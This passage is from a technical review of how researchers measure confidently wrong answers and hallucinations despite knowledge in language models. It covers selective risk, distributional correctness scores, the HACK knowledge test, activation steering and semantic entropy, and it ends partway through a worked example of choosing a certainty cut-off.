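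An AUROC for all answers can also overstate how well a signal works among the confident ones. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters answer questions about company filings, and called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Across all answers, scores based on token probabilities had an AUROC of at most 0.71, and the models' own true-or-false assessments had one of 0.66 to 0.73. Among the confident answers to FinQA, the larger of the two question sets, the best of these signals had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63. Selecting for one kind of confidence leaves less variation in the others, so some decline is expected, but it still matters because a filter would let these confident answers through.

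### Risk and coverage

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs a cut-off, τ. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(τ) = answers with confidence of at least τ / all questions

selective risk(τ) = wrong answers with confidence of at least τ / answers with confidence of at least τ

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence cut-off changes. In the example of 1,000 answers, the curve reveals the problem because the risk is 100% when the system gives only its 20 most confident answers. Reporting a single point can hide this. If the system withholds its 80 least confident answers, coverage is 92% and risk is only 2.2%, but it still gives its 20 most confident answers, all wrong.

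The curve also depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would be the same whether the top 2% of answers had a confidence of 0.99 or 0.6.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. An error near the top of the ranking counts at nearly every level, and at low coverage it makes up a large share of the few answers given. Among 100 answers, an error in first place adds about seven times as much to the area as one in 50th place.

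Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive. They propose dividing by all questions instead:

generalized risk(τ) = wrong answers with confidence of at least τ / all questions

If we average this quantity over coverage, an error ranked first counts only about twice as much as one ranked 50th. By contrast, the malware study used a version of AURC because it emphasises confident errors.

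The heavier weighting suits a test of confident errors only if the reference answers are reliable, because a mistake in the answer key can cause a confident correct answer to be scored as a confident error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models disagreed with the key on the same six questions, including one where the key listed B and every model chose D. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

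### Scoring the whole distribution

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, tries to separate confident errors from honest doubt with a score that covers every option, including "I don't know". If p is the probability on the right answer, W the total on all wrong answers and k the probability on "I don't know", the distributional correctness score is

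DCS = (p − W) × (1 − k)

The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in wrong answers, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. Complete abstention scores 0. Burns also allows weights on p and W, which set how confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile, much like the error penalties described earlier.

Burns compares two models that each put 40% on the right answer, so they would have the same accuracy. The model that puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know" scores −0.19, while the one that puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know" scores 0.12.

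Burns tested six small language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama-3.1-8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678.

A negative score can reflect guessing rather than confident error, because W is the total probability of all the wrong options. A model that guesses by spreading its probability evenly over four options has p = 0.25 and W = 0.75, so it scores −0.5. A model that strongly favours a falsehood, with 0.75 on one wrong option and 0.25 on the right one, gets the same score. With only two options, an even spread scores 0, so averages from benchmarks with different numbers of options are hard to compare.

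A model can also raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If it is 60% sure of one of two options, its expected score is 0.04 when it reports 0.6 and 0.4, but 0.2 when it reports complete certainty in the likelier option. Burns deliberately did not make DCS a proper scoring rule, arguing that factual questions have fixed answers and that the aim is to reward trustworthy behaviour, not accurate probabilities. This is a serious drawback for measuring confident errors, because a model trained to maximise the score would learn to report certainty whenever it was more than 50% sure.

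### The overconfident-wrong rate

A more direct approach is to count the confident errors. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, calls an answer overconfidently wrong if it is wrong and its confidence exceeds a fixed cut-off. The overconfident-wrong rate is the number of such answers divided by all items, including any on which the model abstained:

overconfident-wrong rate = wrong answers above the confidence cut-off / all items

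The share of all answers that are confident errors is the generalized risk at a single cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.9, the calibrated model makes 500 confident errors in 10,000 answers, and the resulting rate of 5% makes them visible.

An audit of legal assistants, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), used the same kind of measure, counting wrong outputs with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Meta AI made such errors in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity AI in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%.

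As with the hallucination rate, the result depends on the denominator. The table applies three denominators to Wang's results on FinQA, where an answer counts as confident if all eight samples gave it.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| Confident errors, out of all questions | 19% | 14% | 5% |
| Confident errors, out of confident answers | 23% | 20% | 15% |
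| Confident errors, out of all errors | 62% | 44% | 13% |

Qwen3-8B is the most accurate of the three models, but it makes more than three times as many confident errors as Llama-3.1-8B, the least accurate. Someone choosing a model by accuracy would pick the one whose mistakes are hardest to notice.

Calibration error and the share of errors made with high confidence can rank models differently. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge whether a text contains a hallucination, so an error here is a wrong verdict. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol made 69% of its errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 47% for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and between 10% and 30% for the other four models. But gpt-6-luna had the higher calibration error, at 0.187 compared with 0.157 for gpt-6-sol.

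But gpt-6-sol gave 88% of all its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9. If its confidence had carried no information, about 88% of its errors would also have had confidence that high. The 69% therefore largely reflects how rarely the model gave a lower confidence. The comparison is also uneven, because gpt-6-sol stated its own probabilities when asked, while the other models returned a probability for each verdict directly. The overconfident-wrong rate for gpt-6-luna was roughly 15% of all verdicts, since it was highly confident in 65% of its verdicts and wrong in 23% of those.

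Marking errors can change these shares considerably. In the audit of financial research, when the models had to find the evidence among irrelevant documents, they stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. Sánchez then found that the marking program had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million". Under provisional corrected marking, the share fell to about 50%. (The audit's own "confident wrong" percentage counts all wrong answers that a model gave before its search budget ran out, whatever their confidence.)

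The overconfident-wrong rate also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that different methods rate different wrong answers as highly confident, and that the pattern changes with the set of questions. Like the hallucination rate, the overconfident-wrong rate can fall simply because a model abstains more, so it means little unless coverage is reported with it.

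### What abstention removed in one experiment

Okutomi's experiment shows how much information the overconfident-wrong rate can add to accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no questions on 11 subjects under three sets of instructions, and stated the probability that each answer was right. The first set required an answer, the second allowed the model to abstain if a question was too vague, and the third also asked it to criticise its own reasoning before deciding. The cut-off for high confidence was 0.8. In the table, the rows for all wrong answers and for less confident wrong answers are derived from Okutomi's other figures.

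| | Answer required | Cautious abstention | Self-critique with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.427 | 0.571 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.639 | 0.744 | 0.674 |
| Right, out of all questions | 0.639 | 0.318 | 0.385 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 0.361 | 0.109 | 0.186 |
| Overconfidently wrong | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| Wrong with less confidence | 0.150 | 0.081 | 0.122 |

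With self-critique, accuracy on answered questions rose by only 3.5 percentage points, but the overconfident-wrong rate fell by 70%, while errors made with less confidence fell by about 19%. The major drawback was that right answers fell from 64% of all questions to 39%.

Some of the confident errors that disappeared became less confident errors, not right answers or abstentions. If the model repeated a wrong answer but lowered its stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, the error moved to the next row of the table. The answer is still false, though the lower confidence helps a reader who sees it.

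The same study provides evidence against relying on the rate. Self-critique improved results in some subjects, most of all medical epidemiology and social statistics, and worsened them in others, such as literature and technical standards. Okutomi tested which measures of the original answers predicted where self-critique would help, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings match exactly.

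| Measure of the original answers | Correlation with the benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.88 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Error rate | 0.85 | 0.52 to 1.00 |
| Overconfident-wrong rate | 0.71 | 0.18 to 0.97 |

The plain error rate predicted the benefit better than the rate of confident errors did. With only 11 subjects, the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so more data could easily change the order of the three measures. The Brier score also had an advantage because Okutomi defined the benefit as the fall in a Brier-type loss, which made the original score part of the quantity it was predicting. Even so, the result does not support the idea that counting confident errors is the best way to decide where a mitigation method is worth using.

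### Whether confident errors are fragile

If confident errors were unstable, a developer could expose them by disturbing the model slightly and looking for unusually large changes. Okutomi tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, Okutomi added small random noise to the numerical form of the input text 40 times and measured how far the model's internal state moved relative to the size of the noise.

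Questions that gpt-4.1-mini had answered wrongly with high confidence produced about the same movement as questions it had answered correctly with high confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 17.11 and 16.82, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.65 to 1.28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was practically zero. Okutomi concludes that some confident errors may be stable, meaning that the model settles firmly on a false answer.

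The test is indirect because the confident errors came from gpt-4.1-mini, while the internal states came from open models that never answered the questions for this comparison. The test also used only 40 questions of each kind, too few to rule out a small difference. A fairer test would disturb each model on questions that it had itself answered confidently but wrongly.

An answer can also be stable under slight noise yet depend strongly on the prompt. In the hydrochloric acid example, adding noise too small to change the confident wrong answer would not have shown that the plain prompt produced the right one.

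## Testing whether the model knew the answer

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues test a model's knowledge by asking it each question six times under a plain prompt. They then switch to a different prompt and repeat the questions it got right all six times, to look for hallucinations despite knowledge (HK+).

### Six answers to each question

Simhi and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They kept only questions whose reference answer is at most five tokens long.

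Each prompt gives three other questions with their answers, then the question being tested. The model produces one greedy answer and five sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, and a program checks whether each exactly matches the reference answer. If all six match, the model counts as knowing the answer. If none match, the errors count as hallucinations from lack of knowledge (HK−). Simhi and colleagues drop questions with one to five matches.

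| | All six right | One to five right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

The small middle group suggests that most questions are clear cases, but a low temperature also helps keep the group small. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a single wrong answer 0.3, and each is one token long. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of sampling the right answer rises to about 0.84, and greedy generation always picks it. The chance that the greedy answer and all five sampled answers are right is then 0.84 to the power of five, or about 43%. If the two probabilities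 are swapped, the chance of six wrong answers is also 43%. The test can therefore label an answer "known" or "unknown" even when the model gives substantial probability to both the right and the wrong answer.

The test's exact settings seem to matter little. Simhi and colleagues ran eight versions of the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with temperatures of up to 1.5, more samples, longer answers and different worked examples. On average, two versions gave the same label to 92% to 94% of questions, depending on the model.

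The exception was a version with no worked examples, which agreed with the others on only about 80% of questions. That version is in 7 of the 28 possible pairs, so the other 21 must have agreed on roughly 96% to 98%. The labels are therefore stable when the temperature changes, but much less stable when the worked examples are removed.

### Prompts that induce errors

Simhi and colleagues wrote four types of prompt to produce errors on known questions. Each puts some text before the question and includes one worked example. For each type, the table gives the lowest and highest share of known questions that the prompts led any of the three models to answer wrongly.

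| Prompt type | Example | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A hesitant speaker, full of "um" and "uh", asks for help with some tough questions | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | Bob, the weaker of two students, has to answer questions in a very hard test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
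| Realistic | An instruction to be clear, concise and factual, and to leave out anything uncertain | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |

Under the truthful prompts, Gemma's answer for the name of a solid with five flat faces changed from "pentahedron" to "pentagon", and Mistral's answer for the location of the Java Trench changed from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

These percentages apply only to questions the model knows. Across all TriviaQA questions, Llama makes errors despite knowledge (HK+) on about 3.5% under the truthful prompts, while 30.6% are HK− questions. HK+ errors are therefore about a tenth of the two groups combined on TriviaQA, and about a twentieth on Natural Questions.

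The type of prompt made little difference. On TriviaQA, each model's error rate varied by at most 1.5 percentage points between a prompt that asked for accuracy and one that told a misspelled story about a struggling student. This suggests that much of the effect comes from something the prompts share, and the obvious candidate is the drop from three worked examples to one. The knowledge labels were already sensitive to removing the examples altogether. A plain prompt with one example and no added text would show how many errors the missing examples cause by themselves.

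The wording probably has some effect too, because different prompt types produced different errors in the same model. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of errors using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ranged from 0.29 to 0.47. If the sets were equally large, 45% to 64% of the errors under one prompt type also occurred under another. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the worked example can change along with the prompt.

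A separate problem with the Alice-Bob story is that some of the model's errors may be imitations of a weak student. In the story, most students get at most three of the four questions right, two are enough to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. A base model's task is to continue the text plausibly, and Bob's answers would plausibly include some mistakes.

Simhi and colleagues wrote 56 realistic prompts, including plain requests such as "Please help me with the next questions!" The rates above come from ten of these prompts, but the later certainty experiments use all 56, divided into seven groups. One group is the Alice-Bob story, which contains spelling mistakes, so the set is only loosely realistic.

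Four graduate students rated five of the prompts for neutrality on a scale from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The average was 2.56, about midway between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral". This is clearly lower than the 3.60 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

### Right answers marked wrong

Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of how it is written. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 randomly chosen errors by hand and found one that was essentially correct. That is only 2.5%, but with so small a sample, the true share of errors that are essentially correct could be as high as about 13%.

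Mismarking also affects HK+ more than the overall error rate, because models answer most known questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 known questions correctly under a new prompt. If the program rejects 1% of those correct answers because the new prompt changed their phrasing, it adds about 10 false errors to the 50 real ones. About one in six of the recorded HK+ errors would then be a correct answer marked wrong.

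For the certainty experiments, Simhi and colleagues looked for the reference anywhere in the first ten tokens. From the remaining errors, they removed answers that contained a synonym of the reference, shared more than half of its word stems or differed from it by only a letter or two. These filters removed between 10% and 45% of the errors.

Simhi and colleagues deliberately made the filters harsh and probably removed some real errors, so that range isn't an estimate of how many were mismarked. They did not apply these filters to the HK+ rates in the table above, so those rates may be somewhat too high. Filters of this kind can't catch a flawed reference answer, such as the one for the *Lost in Space* question, which has two defensible answers.

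### Checking the labels by steering

Simhi and colleagues used activation steering to check whether HK+ and HK− are really different. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to push it towards a certain kind of output. This adds no outside facts, so in principle it can produce a right answer only if the model already has the relevant information.

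They first recorded activations at the last token of each answer. They averaged these over right answers to get F and over hallucinations to get H. The difference, F − H, points from hallucinated answers towards truthful ones. During the test, they changed each activation E to

E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the push. They used a strength of 5 and applied it to 48 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions in the text. They chose the 48 heads whose activations best separated right answers from hallucinations.

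For each prompt type, they sampled 1,000 HK+ errors, 1,000 HK− errors and 1,000 right answers. They used 70% to calculate the direction, 10% to choose settings and 20% for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random splits. The table gives the share of errors that steering corrected, from the lowest to the highest average across the four prompt types.

| | HK− corrected | HK+ corrected |
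|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 4.7–6.6% | 18.1–21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–16.8% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6.2–7.4% | 13.6–18.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 3.9–6.9% | 7.3–13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 2.2–5.4% | 11.2–19.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 4.0–6.0% | 12.9–23.2% |

For every model, question set and prompt type, steering corrected more HK+ errors, where the model had given the right answer before, than HK− errors, where it hadn't. If the six-answer test had sorted questions at random, steering should have worked equally well on both groups. In a smaller trial with Llama on Natural Questions, doubling the steering strength raised the share of HK+ errors corrected from 13% to 29%, but the share of HK− errors corrected only from 2.4% to 3.6%.

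However, the selection of cases may explain part of the gap, as with the factual instruction in the 2024 paper. The right answer to an HK+ question is probably still nearly as likely as the wrong one, so almost any disturbance would correct some of these answers. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the improvement depends on steering towards the truth.

Simhi and colleagues also used a different steering direction for each group, calculating H from HK+ errors for HK+ cases and from HK− errors for HK− cases. The HK− direction runs from questions the model can't answer to questions it can, so it may partly capture how familiar a question is. A fairer comparison would also apply the HK+ direction to HK− errors.

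Even without these problems, steering would validate the groups but not the label on any one question. It left roughly 80% or more of the HK+ errors uncorrected in most settings, and a failed correction doesn't mean the model lacked the answer. It also corrected some HK− errors, so the model probably did have a few of those answers. Simhi and colleagues take this as a sign that better knowledge tests are needed.

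Steering would be a poor remedy at this strength. Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Llama knows, it gets about 52 wrong under the realistic prompts. Steering would correct 8 of those, but it would also make about 3% of the right answers wrong, adding 29 new errors.

### Whether one wording can establish knowledge

Six matching answers are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem, because all six come from the same prompt. Repeating the prompt rules out a lucky sample, but the model may still have a default answer that happens to be correct. For example, a model that always answers "London" when it doesn't know which British city a question is about will pass the test whenever the answer is London. Kim and colleagues later used paraphrases of the question in their knowledge test, which makes such accidents less likely.

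*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing facts in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. The test counts a model as knowing a fact only if it can answer two wordings of the question in each direction. The model answers each of the four questions eight times at a temperature of 1, and more than half of its gradable answers to each question must be right. Another model grades the answers by meaning, which avoids the problem of exact matching.

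A separate test checks whether a model has encoded a fact, meaning stored it in some form. The model is given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact and asked to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If it can do either reliably, the fact counts as encoded.

Calderon and colleagues applied both tests to 13 models and 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the study, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

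This challenges the HK− label in particular. A model that can complete a fact in its original passage but can't produce it when asked a bare question could easily score zero out of six, and *HACK* would then attribute the error to a lack of knowledge. The problem is probably smaller for the models in *HACK* than for frontier models, since Calderon and colleagues find that larger models encode more facts. For a frontier model, many answers in the "none right" column might be failures of recall.

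Whether an error gets the HK+ label depends partly on how knowledge is defined. Calderon and colleagues don't count a model as knowing an answer if it stops giving that answer when the wording changes. By that standard, "hallucination despite knowledge" is close to a contradiction, and they would call the fact encoded but not reliably known. Under either definition, a better prompt might still get the model to state the fact.

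### A separate set of questions for each model

Models know different things, so researchers have to build a new set of HK+ and HK− questions for each one. Among the three models in *HACK*, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of questions whose answers each model knew was around 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

Their errors overlapped much less. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that two models both knew and compared which ones each model got wrong under the same type of prompt. The similarity was between 0.09 and 0.16. (The paper describes the denominator as all the questions both models knew. That can't be right for TriviaQA, where error rates never exceeded 6.4%, so the denominator was presumably the questions that either model got wrong.)

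Assuming both models in a pair made the same number of errors, they shared roughly 17% to 28% of them. This overlap is low, but higher than the 4% to 14% or so that their error rates would predict if errors fell at random among known questions. Some questions therefore seem to cause trouble for several models, perhaps because they have a tempting wrong answer or a flawed reference answer.

Building separate sets takes a lot of computation. Testing one model on TriviaQA requires about 144,000 answers before any attempt to induce an error. Separate sets also make models harder to compare, because each model is scored on its own errors. If one model has a higher CM-Score than another under the same mitigation method, the mitigation may have worked better on that model, or its errors may have been easier to remove.

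### Reading knowledge from the probabilities

*HACK* infers knowledge from one prompt and errors from another, so any difference between the prompts could explain the result. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* avoids this problem by using a single prompt. When the model begins its answer, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start an accepted form of the right answer. If the total is at least 0.2 and the final answer is still wrong, they call the error a commitment failure.

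In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" (for a form beginning with "Cathedral") 0.131 and "St" 0.115. With smaller variants, the tokens that begin the right answer totaled about 0.5. But greedy generation picked "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token, at 0.312.

Each model in the study answered 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table shows results for six of the nine instruction-tuned models. Its last column counts only cases like St Basil's, in which the model's first token was wrong.

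| | Wrong answers | At least 0.2 on the right answer | First token also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 28% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The large gap between the last two columns weakens the headline result. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer but its later tokens did not, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" and the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favored Adam Smith, because that probability may have come from Adam Levine. The researchers acknowledge this, and they use only the stricter cases in their closer analysis of why models choose the wrong token.

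Some of the other cases may be marking errors. According to the paper, an answer counts as wrong if it doesn't contain an accepted form of the right one. By that rule, "George Washington Carver" should pass when the answer is "George Washington", yet the paper lists it as a typical failure. The marking program may have been stricter than the paper describes, and if so, it could also have rejected right answers.

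The stricter cases are better evidence of errors despite knowledge. They make up a larger share of errors in larger Llama models, both because those models make fewer errors overall and because the number of such cases doubled, from 84 at 1 billion parameters to 170 at 70 billion. Even so, a probability of 0.2 is a low threshold for knowledge. A model that splits its probability between the right answer and one or two others would meet it, but would often fail the requirement for six right answers out of six.

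These cases also include fewer highly confident errors than the paper's language suggests. The average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama, but stayed near 0.3 in the base models. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make large models more confident in their wrong answers, though an average of 0.57 is far below the 0.98 for the "hydrogen gas" answer.

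### Easy questions and the strongest models

All of the models in *HACK* are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the best models may no longer fail at things they can do. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that tests this with elementary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a measure of a model's "reliability floor". In one task, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

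The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models several times and compared two scores. The lenient score shows whether a model can solve the tasks in a family given repeated chances. The strict score gives credit only if the model is right on every attempt at every variant.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and scored 100% on the lenient measure. Their scores on the strict measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. Even that model was inconsistent on about 10 of the 136 families. Across all 18 models, the lenient and strict scores differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

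This gap resembles the HK+ rate because both count failures on tasks the model has shown it can do. But the exam's evidence of ability is much weaker. A model gets credit on the lenient measure for one success in several attempts, while *HACK* counts a later error as HK+ only after six successes out of six. Many of the exam's inconsistent families would fall into the middle group that *HACK* drops.

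The tasks differ too. The exam mostly tests perception, counting and simple reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so it is weak evidence of how well models recall facts.

The failure rates also don't represent easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to most people. Those five models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The exam does show that a leading model can answer a simple question correctly once and get the same question wrong the next time.

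## Measuring certainty and choosing the cut-off

The knowledge test identifies hallucinations despite knowledge (HK+). Researchers then need to find the ones the model made with high certainty. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measure certainty in three ways and choose a cut-off for each. An HK+ error above the cut-off counts as certainty misalignment (CM).

### The probability of the first token

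The simplest measure of certainty is the probability the model gives to the first token of its answer. If the model answers "Pacific Ocean", this is the probability of "Pacific". Models often begin with words such as "The answer is", so a program skips a fixed list of these words, along with punctuation and formatting marks, and uses the next token.

Simhi and colleagues explain in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that they ignore the rest of the answer because later tokens often have a high probability whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, once a model has written "Pacific", "Ocean" is very likely to follow.

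The measure misleads when right and wrong answers start with the same token. In the hydrochloric acid example, 0.98 is the probability of the first token, so it shows that the model was nearly certain of "hydrogen", but not that it preferred "gas" to "chloride". Dates cause the same problem in models that split numbers into digits, because nearly all the pre-2000 years a quiz might ask about start with 1.

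CM cases tend to have shorter first tokens than low-certainty hallucinations, and Simhi and colleagues don't know why. Part of the reason may be that a short token can begin many different answers. That can't be the whole reason, because the pattern also appears when they measure certainty by semantic entropy, which compares whole answers.

First-token probability can also understate a model's certainty. A model that splits its probability between "Saint" and "St" may be uncertain only about how to spell the cathedral's name.

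### The gap between the top two tokens

The second measure is the probability of the most likely first token minus that of the second most likely. It can separate cases that have the same first-token probability. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.5. If the second most likely has 0.45, the gap is 0.05, and a slight change of prompt could reverse their order. If no other token has more than 0.02, the gap is at least 0.48.

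When the top token's probability is high, it nearly equals the gap between the top token and the runner-up. If the top token has a probability of 0.98, the runner-up can have at most 0.02, so the gap must be between 0.96 and 0.98. Agreement between the two measures therefore adds little evidence about the most certain errors.

The gap has the same weaknesses as the first measure. It is large when right and wrong answers share a first token, and small when the top two tokens begin different spellings of the same answer.

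### Semantic entropy

The third measure compares the meanings of whole answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model judges this, and its judgements matched the researchers' own labels for 92.7% of the TriviaQA answers they checked.

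The ordinary formula for entropy is

SE = − sum over groups of p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Entropy is 0 if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Low entropy therefore means high certainty, so for this measure an error counts as certain when it falls below the cut-off.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the two Paris answers would form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy would fall to 0.33.

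Simhi and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1. When they lowered the temperature for the ten answers to 0.5 for the Mistral models, more hallucinations appeared certain. This is expected because a lower temperature makes the samples more alike.

Semantic entropy can be too high if the grouping is too fine. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The grouping step put these answers in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain although its answers were compatible.

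The entropy estimate can also be too low, because ten samples often miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5% has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested a version of semantic entropy that counts the samples in each group. At the usual sample sizes, it gave lower values on average than a reference estimate that used 100 samples and the model's own probabilities.

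McCabe and colleagues corrected for this partly with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.68 to 0.45. Simhi and colleagues use the model's probabilities as well as its samples, so the size of the bias may differ in their experiments, but their estimate also leaves out any meaning that never appears in the samples.

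Low entropy also shows only that the samples agree with each other. The answer that the program marks as wrong comes from greedy generation and may differ from the one the samples agree on. As the St Basil's example suggests, a model could give the right answer in most samples but a wrong one in greedy generation, and the error would still count as certain.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

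### An entropy formula without weights

The formula that Simhi and colleagues print in both papers is different from the ordinary one:

SE ≈ − (1/C) × sum over groups of ln p(c)

Here C is the number of groups. This formula weights all groups equally, whereas the ordinary formula weights each group by its probability. A rare answer therefore affects the result as much as a common one.

| Probabilities of the groups | Ordinary entropy | Unweighted average |
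|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Under the unweighted formula, a model that gives the same answer 98% of the time looks much less certain than one whose answers are evenly divided, so a single stray sample could make a confident error look uncertain.

The formula comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who call it an unbiased estimate of the ordinary entropy. It isn't, because it averages over distinct groups. An average over all the samples would be unbiased, since common meanings would count more often. Farquhar and colleagues later restored the weights. They also rescaled the group probabilities to add up to one, because their adjustment for answer length could otherwise push the total above one.

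Simhi and colleagues probably used the weighted version in practice. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* includes examples with entropies of 0.14 and 0.23. The weighted formula gives 0.14 when about 97% of the probability is in one group. The unweighted formula gives 0 for one group and at least 0.69 for two or more, so it could produce 0.14 or 0.23 only if the probabilities weren't rescaled to add up to one. That is less likely, because several other examples differ from zero by only about 0.0000000000000002, the kind of rounding error that rescaling leaves.

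### The threshold rule

All three measures give a continuous score, so Simhi and colleagues need a cut-off, T*, to separate certain answers from uncertain ones. They choose the value of t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

Suppose a model gives five wrong answers with certainties of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and five right answers with certainties of 0.65, 0.7, 0.8, 0.92 and 0.95.

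| Cut-off | Wrong answers above it | Right answers below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
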